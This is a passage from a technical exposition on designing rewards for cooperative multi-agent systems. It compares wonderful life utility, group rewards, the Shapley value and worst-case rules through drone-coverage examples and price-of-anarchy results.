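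Updating the average as the agent learns changes the reward for the same joint action over time, so the agent's earlier experience no longer matches its current reward. The designer must also hold the average fixed while the agent compares its options. Otherwise, the average would follow every change in the agent's probabilities, and the agent's expected reward would be its average G minus that same average G. This is zero for every set of probabilities, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

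Wolpert and Tumer avoided the problem by using wonderful life utility with a fixed reference. According to their derivation, each agent should be clamped to its own average past action, but for simplicity they gave every agent the same average, as if it chose all its actions equally often. They expected this to be more accurate early on, before the agents had specialised. Even this rough average worked better as a reference than absence did in their bar problem simulations. COMA, a later reinforcement learning method, recalculates an average from each agent's current behaviour.

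### What someone has to know

The team reward requires only a measurement of G. Every other scheme in the table also requires the value of G at a joint action that did not occur. If the designer has a formula for G or a simulator, using a single reference action takes one extra calculation of G per agent, while the aristocrat utility needs G for every action on the agent's list. If the designer can only observe the real system, they can't calculate either one directly.

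Wolpert suggests estimating the average from past records in such cases. In his example, a tournament of two-player games, a player's average result against a particular opponent can serve as an estimate of the expectation. This works when the same situation comes up often enough, but with many agents, the others may rarely repeat the same combination of actions.

The reference also determines how much each agent must know about the others. Suppose a larger fleet chooses among many sites, and G is still the total value of the covered sites. If the reference is absence, a drone earns its site's value when it is alone there and nothing otherwise, so it only has to detect other drones at its own site. If the reference is A, it must also know whether another drone is at A. For the aristocrat utility, it must know which sites the others have covered.

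Wolpert and Tumer give similar counts for the bar problem. If the reference is absence, an agent needs to know the attendance on the night it chose. If the reference is attending every night, it needs the attendance on the other six nights. It needs the attendance on all seven if the reference is the average move or if it receives the team reward. Wolpert and colleagues add that wonderful life utility is often easier to evaluate than G itself, because the parts of G that the agent doesn't affect cancel out and never have to be calculated. Absence therefore suits agents with short-range sensors, even where an average would be less noisy.

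An error in the subtracted term doesn't affect alignment unless it depends on the agent's own action. An estimate of G(c_i, a_-i) based only on the others' actions is still a function of a_-i, so G remains an exact potential however inaccurate the estimate is, and the error can only change the noise. But an agent's own action often determines what it can observe, and then the error may depend on that action.

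Suppose a drone uses A as its reference, sees its teammate only when they are at the same site, and otherwise assumes it is alone. It receives the true G but estimates the subtracted term itself. When the drone is at A and its teammate is at B, it subtracts 10 instead of 14, so its reward is 4 instead of 0. Its rewards for the other three combinations of sites are correct. If the teammate is at A 75% of the time, the expected value of G is 11 when the drone goes to A and 11.5 when it goes to B. But the drone's expected reward is 1 at A and 0.5 at B, so it goes to A.

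## When only groups of agents can share a reward

A robot at the far end of a warehouse may be out of contact with whoever measures G, or nobody may measure G for the whole system. Smyrnakis and Veres note that such limits sometimes leave the designer with only rewards that groups of robots share, and they name wonderful life utility as a reward that still gives a potential game. But their formula is based on the global reward, so it doesn't specify what a group should receive when its members cannot learn G.

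The designer can reward each agent for every part of G it can affect, reward a whole group for the difference it makes to G, or reward a group only for its own results. G is an exact potential under the first two schemes, but the third can give agents incentives that conflict with G.

### Paying each agent for the parts of G it can affect

Suppose G is a sum of local terms, G(a) = g_1(a) + … + g_m(a), and each term depends on the actions of only some agents. Let K_i be the set of terms that agent i can change by any of its possible actions, and let its reward be

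u_i(a) = Σ_{k in K_i} g_k(a).

Each term then goes to the group of all agents that can affect it. Agent i's reward is G minus the terms outside K_i. Agent i cannot change those terms, so its reward has the form G + h_i(a_-i), which makes G an exact potential.

The group for a term must include every agent that could affect that term, even agents that are currently doing something else. Suppose drone 1 can reach sites A and B, worth 10 and 4, and drone 2 can reach A and a third site C, worth 3. With both drones at A, each receives 10. If drone 1 moves to B, it receives 14, because drone 2 still covers A. If drone 1 were rewarded for A only while it was there, moving would cut its reward from 10 to 4, so it would stay at A even though moving raises G by 4.

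Sharing rewards within groups only requires measuring each local term and broadcasting it to the agents that can affect it, without calculating what would have happened under a reference action. In the fleet of 100 independent pairs, each pair receives the value of its own two sites, and the number of trials a drone needs at each site falls from roughly 1,500 under the team reward to about 13. This reduction shrinks as the groups overlap more, and disappears if every drone can reach every site, because every drone then receives the team reward.

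### Replacing a whole group at once

If G doesn't split into local terms, the designer can treat a group S as if it were a single agent. Every member i of S receives

u_i(a) = G(a) − G(c_S, a_-S),

where c_S gives a fixed reference action for each member and a_-S stands for the actions of everyone outside the group. No member's action enters the subtracted term, so the rewards again have the form G + h_i, and G is an exact potential.

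The same cancellation works when several members move together, which isn't true of ordinary wonderful life utility. If two drones move from B to A, the pair's reward, measured against the absence of both, rises from 4 to 10, just as G does.

A group of one gives ordinary wonderful life utility. If the group is the whole team, the subtracted term is the constant G(c), so every agent receives the team reward minus that constant. The table shows the range between these extremes for the fleet of 100 pairs, with absence as the reference and every drone still choosing at random. The variance is for a drone's reward when its own site is fixed, and the last column gives how many trials of each site the drone needs to tell A from B.

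| Drones in each group | Different rewards to calculate | Variance | Trials of each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 14.5 | 13 |
| 2 (one pair) | 100 | 14.5 | 13 |
| 20 | 10 | 165 | 147 |
| 100 | 2 | 835 | 742 |
| 200 | 1 | 1,670 | 1,490 |

Larger groups require fewer reward calculations, and one message can serve many drones, but each drone's reward includes more noise from the group's other members. Pairing the drones that share sites halves the number of rewards without slowing learning. Combining ten unrelated pairs makes learning 11 times slower.

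Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide all the agents into groups called "subworlds". They advise grouping the agents that affect one another most, so that those agents share a goal and cannot work against one another. They call the system "subworld-factored" if any change within one group raises that group's reward exactly when it raises G. Their proof assumes that a group's actions do not alter what agents outside it do later. This is always true when the agents make a single joint decision, so in that case the choice of groups affects only communication and noise.

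*Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Frank at NASA, applies a group reward of this kind to simulated networks. Each agent decides where one router sends the traffic bound for one destination. The agents that serve the same destination form a group, and they try to minimize the difference their traffic makes to the total delay. For example, suppose the delay at a router is the cube of its load, and the router carries 3 units of traffic, one of which belongs to the group. The delay is 27 with the group's traffic and 8 without it, a difference of 19. Each packet carries a running total of these differences in its header. The destination adds up the totals from the packets it receives and sends the sum back to the routers that served it, so the agents get their group's reward without a central computer.

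Across two networks and three levels of traffic, the average delay was 8% to 15% lower than with shortest-path routing when both methods had access to the recent load on every router. A version that had to learn the effects of its choices still achieved delays 2% to 6% lower. However, its routers chose at random between their learned path and the path that fully informed shortest-path routing would have taken, so they did not rely on local information alone. The experiment also included no comparison with individual rewards or the team reward, so it cannot show how much the grouping contributed.

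### Agents that belong to several groups

Groups can overlap. Suppose that each group S pays its members G(a) − G(c_S, a_-S), and that agent i belongs to m_i groups and receives the sum of their payments:

u_i(a) = m_i G(a) − Σ_{S containing i} G(c_S, a_-S).

When agent i moves alone, none of the subtracted terms changes, so its reward changes by m_i times the change in G. This makes the game a weighted potential game. If drones 1 and 2 form one group and drones 2 and 3 form another, a move that raises G by 4 raises the moving drone's reward by 4 if it is drone 1 or 3, and by 8 if it is drone 2.

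The equilibria stay the same. Because the factor m_i is constant, it also cannot distort an agent's choice when the agent is unsure what the others will do. But it does scale the reward. If a drone belongs to two groups and learns with a temperature setting, the effect is the same as halving the temperature. Dividing each agent's total reward by m_i makes G an exact potential again.

Overlapping groups need no such correction when each group's reward is based on a different local term of G. Even if an agent belongs to many groups, the groups' rewards together count each part of G only once.

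### Paying a group only for its own results

The easiest scheme to run rewards each group for its own results, even if its members affect other groups. Suppose two groups of drones survey neighbouring valleys and share a radio channel. One drone in each group decides whether to send photographs or video. Sending video adds 3 to its own group's result, but the interference takes 5 from the other group's.

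| Group 1, group 2 | Result of group 1 | Result of group 2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, photographs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Video, photographs | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Photographs, video | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Video, video | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If each group receives only its own result, it always earns 3 more by switching to video. Both groups therefore send video, and G ends at its lowest value. The members of a group agree about what to do, because the harm falls outside the group.

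As in the rush-hour example, any change that improves everyone's results also raises G, so checking that condition would not catch the failure. Wolpert and colleagues rejected it for groups for the same reason. A designer should instead check changes made by one group at a time.

Effects on other groups cause misalignment only when they are large enough to reverse the sign of the total change in G. If the interference lowered the other group's result by only 2, switching to video would still raise G by 1, so the group's own result and G would both rise.

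Both aligned schemes fix the problem in the example. Under the local-terms scheme, the drone that chooses the format receives the sum of both results, because it affects both. That sum falls by 2 when the drone switches to video. If the designer instead replaces the whole group, with photographs as the reference, the group earns 0 for photographs and −2 for video, whatever the other group sends.

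### Range-restricted rewards

Physical range often determines which results an agent can affect. Akbel and Kalaycıoğlu (2024), in *A Performance Comparison of Utility Functions for Game Theory Based Weapon-Target Assignment*, simulate naval vessels that must decide which incoming threats to engage. They borrow a range-restricted reward from earlier research on assigning vehicles to targets. This reward gives each vessel the total value earned at all targets within its range. This is the local-terms scheme, so it should be aligned as long as a vessel's range includes every target it can engage.

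Akbel and Kalaycıoğlu nevertheless conclude that alignment fails when ranges overlap. In their example, two vessels can each reach two threats. Countering the stronger threat is worth 0.505, and the weaker one 0.175. Their payoff table gives a vessel 0.505 for choosing the stronger threat and nothing for choosing the weaker one, whatever the other vessel does. Both vessels therefore choose the stronger threat, and the weaker one gets through.

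Those payoffs do not follow from the formula. Both threats are in range of both vessels, so each vessel should receive 0.505 if both choose the stronger threat, 0.175 if both choose the weaker one and 0.68 if they split up. Akbel and Kalaycıoğlu give the same figures for the team reward, and the only equilibria are the two in which the vessels split up. The failure comes from rewarding a vessel for its own choice alone, not from the overlap.

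In a larger test with two strong threats, one weak threat and three vessels, they report a G of 1.010 for their range-restricted payoffs and 1.185 for wonderful life utility. The second figure is the value of countering all three threats. Their version of wonderful life utility also departs from its formula. When both vessels choose the stronger threat, it gives 0.505 to one and nothing to the other, although neither makes a difference if the other is there. The simulation supports rewarding vessels for what they add, but it does not test either reward exactly.

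Sometimes an agent can't observe everyone who affects its own part of G. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) point out that if agents calculate their marginal contribution as if the agents they can't observe did not exist, there may be no pure equilibrium.

Three drones and our two sites are enough to show this. Drone 1 sees only drone 2, drone 2 sees only drone 3, and drone 3 sees only drone 1. A drone calculates that it adds nothing at a site where it sees another drone, so it always prefers the other site. The drones would stop moving only if each were at a different site from the drone it sees, which is impossible with two sites. Once both sites are covered, G stays at its maximum of 14, but some drone always prefers to move.

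Singh and Brown also prove a limit for coverage problems that do have equilibria. If even one agent cannot observe another, no reward rule of the type they study can guarantee more than half of the best possible G.

### Locality depends on G

Choosing a better reference action can reduce how much each agent must know, but only up to a point. Li and Marden (2013), in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, measure the locality of an agent's reward by the set of agents whose actions affect it. They observe that under wonderful life utility this set results from the method and the structure of G, so it may not match the agents' communication links.

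This follows from the definition of a potential, which requires agent i's reward to change by as much as G does when agent i moves. If that change in G depends on what agent j is doing, the reward must depend on agent j too, no matter which term the designer subtracts.

Suppose three generators with outputs v_1, v_2 and v_3 should together produce 6 units, and let G be −(v_1 + v_2 + v_3 − 6)². The best output for generator 1 is 6 − v_2 − v_3, so any aligned reward for it must depend on v_3. If generator 1 can communicate only with generator 2, the designer cannot give it an aligned reward.

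Li and Marden's remedy is to enlarge the game so that each agent has both its own value and an estimate of every agent's value. At each step, an agent can change its own value and pass parts of its estimates to its neighbours in the communication network. With n agents, each starts by estimating its own value at n times the true value and everyone else's at zero. When an agent changes its value, it adds n times the change to its estimate of that value. Passing an amount to a neighbour subtracts it from one agent's estimate and adds it to the other's. The agents' estimates of any value therefore always average to the true one.

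For example, if generator 1 produces 1 unit, the three generators' initial estimates of v_1 are 3, 0 and 0. Generator 1 passes 2 to generator 2, which passes 1 on to generator 3, so all three now have the correct figure of 1. If generator 1 then raises its output to 2, the estimates become 4, 1 and 1, which average to the new output of 2.

Each agent minimizes the global cost, calculated from its own estimates and again from those of each neighbour, plus a penalty for disagreement between its estimates and theirs. Li and Marden prove that this is a state based potential game, an extension of potential games in which the potential depends on the current values and estimates as well as on the actions. The potential is the sum of the global costs calculated from each agent's estimates, plus a penalty for all the disagreements.

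At an equilibrium, every estimate is correct and the values minimize the true global cost. In a conference paper with the same title, Li and Marden give mild conditions on the communication network for this result. For instance, it holds in any connected network with an odd number of agents, such as the three generators.

The method applies when the global cost is smooth and convex and the agents choose from continuous ranges, so it doesn't cover drones choosing between sites. In the problems it covers, ordinary wonderful life utility already has only optimal equilibria, because a smooth convex cost that no agent can reduce alone is at its minimum. The extra variables are useful because agents then need to communicate only with their neighbours, but each agent has to store and update n estimates.

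### Groups that decide together

So far, the members of a group have shared a reward but chosen their actions separately. This leaves them stuck wherever an improvement requires two agents to change their actions at once. In the earlier example with equilibria worth 2 and 300, a pair choosing together would pick the one worth 300.

*Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies teams in which any group of up to k agents can choose its actions jointly to maximize G. A joint action is a k-strong Nash equilibrium if no such group can raise G by changing its own actions. With k = 1, this is an ordinary pure equilibrium of the team reward, and with k = n, it is a global optimum. One always exists, because a joint action that maximizes G meets this condition for every k. *Bridging the Gap Between Central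 and Local Decision-Making* applies the same idea to congestion games, where the designer minimizes a cost.

A group S that decides together can use the reward G(a) − G(c_S, a_-S) in place of G, since the two differ by the same amount for every joint choice the group could make. The sum of its members' individual wonderful life utilities would not work, because for the two drones that sum is zero at any site they share.

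The groups may overlap, so an agent can decide with different partners at different times. In *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues use overlapping groups instead of fixed, separate ones because, they argue, overlap helps to connect decisions in different parts of the system. They measure the benefit by the k-strong price of anarchy, which is the value of G at the worst k-strong equilibrium divided by its best possible value. They also show how to calculate the guaranteed level of this ratio with a linear program.

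For coverage problems with n agents, this program has a simple solution. The worst k-strong equilibrium achieves at least

(n − 1) / (2n − k − 1)

of the best possible G, and no higher fraction holds in every such problem. To derive the guarantee, start at a k-strong equilibrium, choose k agents at random and switch them to their actions in an optimal joint action. G cannot rise, whichever agents are in the group. Let N be the value of the sites covered only at the optimum, L the value of those covered only at the equilibrium, and B the value of those covered at both.

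Each site in N gains coverage with probability at least k/n, and each site in L loses it with probability at most k/n. A site in B can lose coverage only if the group includes an agent that covers it at the equilibrium and leaves out a different agent that covers it at the optimum. This happens with probability at most (k/n) × r, where r = (n − k)/(n − 1). Since the average gain cannot exceed the average loss, N ≤ L + rB. The best possible G is N + B and the equilibrium value is L + B, so the best possible G is at most 1 + r times the equilibrium value. The equilibrium therefore achieves at least 1/(1 + r) of the best possible G, which is the formula.

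With 20 agents, the guarantee is 50% when they decide alone, 51% in pairs, 56% in groups of up to five and 66% in groups of up to ten. Small groups therefore improve the worst case very little. Ferguson and colleagues note that the designer can also raise the guarantee for 20 separate agents to about 63% by giving them a function other than G to maximize. Agents that maximize G would have to decide in groups of up to nine to match that.

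Larger groups also need more computation. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint choices to compare, and a team of 20 contains 15,504 different groups of five. Ferguson and colleagues compared group sizes from one to five over 100 runs of a simulation in which 25 agents shared 100 resources. Extra agents at a resource helped at first but eventually got in each other's way. Larger groups gained more from each joint decision and reached high values of G more regularly, but smaller groups reached modest values with fewer evaluations of G.

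## How good the equilibria are, and how other ways of dividing the reward compare

Because G is the potential under wonderful life utility, a joint action that maximises G is always an equilibrium. But the agents may settle on a worse equilibrium, as in the earlier example with equilibria worth 2 and 300.

The price of anarchy is the value of G at the worst pure equilibrium divided by its best possible value, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best pure equilibrium. In the example, they are 2/300 and 1. Some authors, including Garrido-Merchán, invert the ratios, so larger numbers are worse. A designer often has to choose the reward scheme before knowing which sites exist or which drones can reach them, so most results give the lowest ratio across a class of problems.

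Wonderful life utility always has a price of stability of 1. Its price of anarchy depends on G.

### Diminishing returns guarantee half of the best value

G is submodular if an agent adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller team contained in it. For two sets of agents' choices S and T, with S contained in T, and any further choice x,

G(S with x) − G(S) ≥ G(T with x) − G(T).

Site coverage has this property. A drone at site A adds 10 if nobody else is there and nothing if somebody is.

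If G is submodular, never falls when an agent joins, and is not negative when nobody acts, then every pure equilibrium under wonderful life utility achieves at least half of the best possible G. Adrian Vetta proved this in 2002 for a broader class of games, and Jason Marden and Adam Wierman applied it to dividing rewards among artificial agents in 2013.

To see why, let a be an equilibrium and a* a best joint action, and use absence as the reference. Imagine that a second copy of the team joins the agents at a, and that the copies take their actions from a* one at a time. Adding agents never lowers G, so the doubled team achieves at least G(a*). When agent i's copy arrives, it joins a team that already contains everyone in a_-i. By diminishing returns, it adds no more than the action a*_i would add to a_-i alone. Therefore

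G(a*) ≤ G(a) + Σ_i [G(a*_i, a_-i) − G(absent, a_-i)].

Each bracket is the reward agent i would get by switching to a*_i. Since a is an equilibrium, this is at most the agent's current reward u_i(a), so G(a*) ≤ G(a) + Σ_i u_i(a).

The rewards also add up to no more than G(a), because if the agents join the team one at a time, each adds at least as much on joining as it adds to the complete team, and these additions sum to G(a) minus the value with nobody acting. So G(a*) ≤ 2G(a). The reference action does not affect the equilibria, so the guarantee holds for every other reference action too.

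*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) identifies wonderful life utility with what Vetta called a "basic utility system". Vetta's wider class requires only that each agent receive at least its marginal contribution and that the rewards add up to at most G. The proof uses only these two conditions, so it also covers the equal split in coverage problems.

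### An equilibrium worth exactly half

No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Suppose agent 1 can take site X or site Y, each worth 1, while agent 2 can take X or a worthless site Z. If agent 1 takes X and agent 2 takes Z, G is 1. It stays at 1 if agent 1 moves to Y or if agent 2 moves to X, so neither agent gains by moving alone. The best joint action sends agent 1 to Y and agent 2 to X, which raises G to 2.

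This equilibrium relies on ties, but removing them barely improves it. If Y is worth 0.99 and Z is worth 0.01, each agent strictly loses by moving alone, and the equilibrium is worth 1.01, compared with a best possible value of 1.99.

Agents may not reach the equilibria that make such bounds tight. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in standard examples of congestion games, these equilibria are unstable when agents adjust their behaviour gradually. They argue that a small change to the numbers can make the equilibria stable, but that agents would then reach them from only a tiny range of starting points.

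Their proof does not cover wonderful life utility, but the modified example behaves similarly. Agent 1 prefers X only if it thinks the probability that agent 2 will take X is below 1%. Agent 2 prefers Z only if it thinks the probability that agent 1 will take X is above 99%. Agents that begin by choosing at random and adjust gradually will therefore very probably find the best joint action. But if the agents start out absent and choose in turn, they always reach a worse equilibrium, because agent 1 takes X, which is worth slightly more than Y, and agent 2 then takes Z.

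Piliouras and colleagues also object that the price of anarchy depends on where G's zero is set. Adding 98 to every value of G in the original example changes no agent's wonderful life utility but raises the ratio from 1/2 to 99/100. Subtracting 1 lowers the ratio to 0, which doesn't contradict the theorem because G is then negative when nobody acts. The ratio is therefore informative only if zero has a real meaning, such as no sites covered.

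### When agents must act together

Without diminishing returns, there may be no useful guarantee of how good an equilibrium is. Suppose G is 10 if two agents both act, 1 if neither acts and 0 if only one does. Doing nothing is an equilibrium, because an agent that acts alone lowers G from 1 to 0. The team can therefore stay at a tenth of the best value, or at a thousandth if G is 1,000 instead of 10 when both act.

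Here an agent's action lowers G by 1 if the other agent does nothing and raises it by 10 if the other acts, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Tasks that need several robots at once often have this structure. Every aligned reward has the same pure equilibria, so none removes the one in which neither agent acts, although two agents that chose their actions jointly would avoid it.

Rewards that are not aligned with G sometimes lead to better outcomes than wonderful life utility does. Suppose the value of a site grows with the square of the number of drones there. Site T yields 1 with one drone and 4 with two, and site S yields 3 and 12. If both drones are at T, each has a wonderful life utility of 4 − 1 = 3 and would also get 3 by going to S alone. Neither gains by moving, so they can stay at T with a G of 4, although G would be 12 if both were at S. Under the equal split, each earns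 2 at T and would earn 3 by going to S alone, so one leaves and the other follows, which raises G to 12.

Researchers usually study such cases with a family of rules. A site r with j agents contributes v_r w(j) to G, where v_r is the site's basic value and w(j) is the factor by which j agents multiply that value, with w(1) = 1. Each agent at the site receives v_r f(j), and the designer chooses f. The equal split sets f(j) = w(j)/j, and wonderful life utility with absence as the reference sets f(j) = w(j) − w(j − 1).

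When a site's value grows with the square of the number of agents, a formula in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) gives a price of anarchy of 1/n for the equal split and 1/(2n − 1) for wonderful life utility. With ten agents, that is 10% and about 5%. Singh and Brown prove that with increasing returns, no rule in this family can guarantee more than n/w(n), regardless of which agents can observe one another. Giving each agent a reward equal to the site's basic value, as if the agent were alone there, achieves that limit.

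### Rewards that add up to G

The equal split has budget balance, meaning that the agents' rewards add up to G, but wonderful life utility does not. With diminishing returns, the rewards add up to at most G, and two drones at the same site get nothing. When agents reinforce one another, the total can exceed G. In the trap above, each agent gets 10 if both act, so the rewards total 20 when G is 10.

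The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also rewards agents for their marginal contributions, but makes the rewards sum to the team's total. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the agents that arrived before it, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. In every order, the agents' additions sum to the team's total, so the averages do too.

Garrido-Merchán compares the two schemes for three agents. The first two each produce 4 alone, and the third produces 1. The first two produce 11 together, either of them produces 8 with the third, and all three produce 14 together.

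| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility, with absence as the reference | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 5.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 14 |

Removing agent 1 lowers the total from 14 to 8, so its wonderful life utility is 6. It adds 4 if it joins first, 7 if it joins second and 6 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 17/3, or about 5.67. Garrido-Merchán attributes the extra 1 in the first row to counting the benefits of teamwork more than once.

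For artificial agents, the imbalance usually does no harm, because the rewards are only signals and nobody has to fund them. Garrido-Merchán notes that the imbalance does matter if a program uses the credits as learning targets that should sum to the team's result. Balancing the budget can also take more computation. An agent's exact Shapley value requires evaluating every group the agent might join, which is 2^(n−1) groups in a team of n, or 524,288 in a team of 20. Programs can estimate it with less work by sampling some of the possible orders in which agents join. Wonderful life utility needs only two values of G for each agent.

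When the agents are interchangeable, the Shapley value is the same as the equal split. When they differ, there may be no pure equilibrium under the equal split. Suppose an expert and a novice each choose one of two identical sites. Alone at a site, the expert produces 10 and the novice 2, but the novice adds nothing when the expert is present. If they share a site, each gets 5, and the expert would gain by moving to the other site and getting 10. If they are apart, the novice would gain by joining the expert and getting 5 instead of 2, so one of them always has a reason to move.

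When the expert and the novice share a site, the Shapley value gives them 9 and 1, and wonderful life utility gives them 8 and 0. Under both schemes, each earns more with a site to itself, so they separate and G reaches its maximum of 12.

Designers can also weight the Shapley value, or give some agents complete priority over others. Suppose drone 1 has priority and keeps the full value of any site it shares. In the original problem, with A worth 10 and B worth 4, drone 1 goes to A and drone 2 goes to B, which gives the best possible G of 14. But suppose B is worth 9 and drone 2 can reach only A. The best plan sends drone 1 to B, for a G of 19, but drone 1 goes to A because it gets 10 there, and G is only 10. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) report in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* that for some submodular G, every choice of weights fails in this way.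 For each choice, there is a problem in which even the best equilibrium achieves only half of the best value.

### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then asked which rules guarantee a pure equilibrium whatever the sites are and whichever sets of sites the agents can choose. They considered all rules that reward an agent separately at each site, based only on who else is there. They found that a rule guarantees a pure equilibrium if and only if it is a weighted Shapley value, possibly with priorities, of some function of the agents present. That function may differ from the site's true value unless the designer also requires budget balance.

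The result has an equivalent version that uses weighted marginal contributions. Every rule with the guarantee is therefore a form of wonderful life utility, but it may reward agents for the difference they make to a function other than G. For example, the equal split at a site worth 10 gives 10 to a lone drone and 5 to each of two drones. These are the marginal contributions to a fictitious site that is worth 10 with one drone and 15 with two. The 15 is the potential at (A, A) from the first section.

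So a designer who chooses between these rules is choosing which function the agents will increase. The result also implies that all such rules produce potential games or slight generalisations of them. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found this surprising, because many games outside that class also have pure equilibria.

The theorem applies when agents may choose several sites at once, and it does not cover rules that use information from outside the site. If each agent can choose only one site, other rules sometimes work.

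### Rules designed for the worst case

If the agents' moves don't always have to increase G, the designer can look for the reward function whose worst equilibrium is as good as possible. The first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) turns this search into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

The idea is to compare an equilibrium with the best joint action, site by site. At a given site, let p agents be present only at the equilibrium, q only at the best joint action, and s at both. Now consider each agent's switch, on its own, from its equilibrium action to its best one. In total, the agents lose p f(p + s) at this site and gain q f(p + s + 1), both multiplied by the site's value. No agent gains by switching from an equilibrium, so the losses across all sites are at least as large as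 the gains. Suppose the designer finds f and a number μ such that

w(q + s) + p f(p + s) − q f(p + s + 1) ≤ μ w(p + s)

for every possible p, q and s. Adding these inequalities over all the sites shows that the best G is at most μ times the equilibrium value. The program chooses f to make μ as small as possible, and Paccagnan and colleagues prove that 1/μ is then the exact price of anarchy.

The example with sites X, Y and Z shows the limit of wonderful life utility. In coverage problems, w(j) is 1 for j ≥ 1, and f is 1 for a lone agent and 0 otherwise. Site X has one agent at the equilibrium and a different one under the best joint action. The left side is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so μ must be at least 2.

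Martin Gairing had already found the best rule for coverage problems in 2009. Under his rule, when up to ten agents can choose the same site, a lone agent receives the site's full value, two agents each receive 0.418 of it, and three each receive 0.254. As this limit on agents grows, the price of anarchy approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives formulas for the worst and best equilibria under any rule where the reward per agent never increases as a site gets more crowded. The table applies these formulas to coverage problems with up to ten agents per site. The last two columns give G at the worst equilibrium in two of the examples above.

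| Rule | Share of site value for each of 1, 2, 3 agents | Guarantee for worst equilibrium | Guarantee for best equilibrium | Drones at A or B (best 14) | Sites X, Y, Z (best 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 100% | 14 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 53% | 53% | 10 | 2 |
| Gairing's rule | 1, 0.418, 0.254 | 63% | 63% | 10 | 2 |
| Full value for everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 1 |

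The team reward is not part of this family, but it has the same equilibria as wonderful life utility and therefore the same guarantees.

Coverage is an extreme case, because a second agent adds nothing. The curvature, c, measures how far returns diminish. It is 0 if every agent adds as much as the first and 1 if the additions eventually shrink to nothing. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) shows that suitable rules guarantee a fraction 1 − c/e of the best possible value, or about 82% when c is one half.

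### The trade-off between the best and worst equilibria

Gairing's rule has the better guarantee for the worst equilibrium, but it does worse than wonderful life utility for the two drones. A drone alone at B receives 4 but would receive 4.18 by joining the other drone at A, so it moves, and G falls from 14 to 10.

To keep the best joint action stable in every coverage problem, the designer has to give nothing to a second agent at a site. If the second agent received any positive share, we could make the other site worth slightly less than that share, and both agents would crowd onto the first. But with sites X, Y and Z, the designer has to give agent 2 something at X, because only its arrival there makes agent 1 move to Y.

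Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for rules that depend only on how many agents are at a site. A rule that guarantees 55% at the worst equilibrium can guarantee at most 85% at the best one. Raising the guarantee at the worst equilibrium to 60% lowers the limit at the best to 75%, and at the maximum of about 63% the two are equal. Wonderful life utility is the only rule in the family that guarantees 100% at the best equilibrium, but it guarantees at most 50% at the worst. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) finds a similar trade-off for tolls on congested networks.

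Giving agents more information removes the conflict. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' solution, each agent finds the most valuable site in its own reach that no other agent covers. It uses wonderful life utility if that site is worth at least as much as the best uncovered site within its own reach or the reach of agents linked to it through a chain of contested sites. Otherwise, it uses Gairing's rule.

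When agent 1 is at X and agent 2 is at Z, agent 2 is alone at a worthless site, while Y is uncovered and within agent 1's reach. Agent 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule and moves to X. Because agent 1 can reach Y, it uses wonderful life utility, which now gives it nothing at X, so it moves to Y. The two drones at A and B never need to switch rules, so their best joint actions stay stable. This scheme guarantees 100% of the optimum at the best equilibrium and about 63% at the worst, but someone has to tell the agents about sites they may be unable to reach.

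The rules also differ in what they require from the designer and the agents:

| Rule | Pure equilibrium | What an agent must know | Calculation | Adds up to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility | Always | What its absence would change | One extra value of G | Not in general |
| Equal split | If agents are interchangeable | The value and number of agents at its sites | One division per site | Yes |
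| Shapley value | Always | Who is at its sites, and what every subgroup would produce | Grows exponentially if agents differ | Yes |
| Worst-case rules | Always in the family above | The value and number of agents at its sites | A linear program in advance | Not in general |

### When some agents cannot see others

Gairing's rule loses its advantage in coverage problems if even one agent can't observe another, because the best possible guarantee then falls to one half (see the previous section). Singh and Brown prove that wonderful life utility achieves this guarantee whenever at least one agent in every pair observes the other, even if each agent calculates its contribution as though the agents it can't see were absent.

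This applies only to problems that have an equilibrium. The three drones from the previous section, each of which sees one of the others, satisfy the condition but never reach one.

Singh and Brown also consider teams in which some agents see nobody but everyone else can see them. Such teams always have an equilibrium. With κ blind agents in a team of n, no rule can guarantee more than the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n, and wonderful life utility achieves this. With three blind agents among ten, the guarantee is 25%. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) had found numerically that wonderful life utility is optimal for these teams before this proof.

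Wonderful life utility loses some of this advantage if returns diminish more slowly than in coverage problems. In Singh and Brown's calculations for sites whose value grows as j^0.75, the rule designed for full information did better than wonderful life utility, even with several blind agents. The gap closed as the number of blind agents increased.

### Typical results and early results

A worst-case guarantee can be far below what usually happens. Paccagnan and Marden tested three rules on 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles chose among 11 targets. Each vehicle had two possible targets and a 0.8 probability of destroying the one it chose. The table compares the theoretical guarantee with the worst equilibrium across all the problems.

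| Rule | Guarantee | Worst result found |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility | 55.6% | 71.5% |
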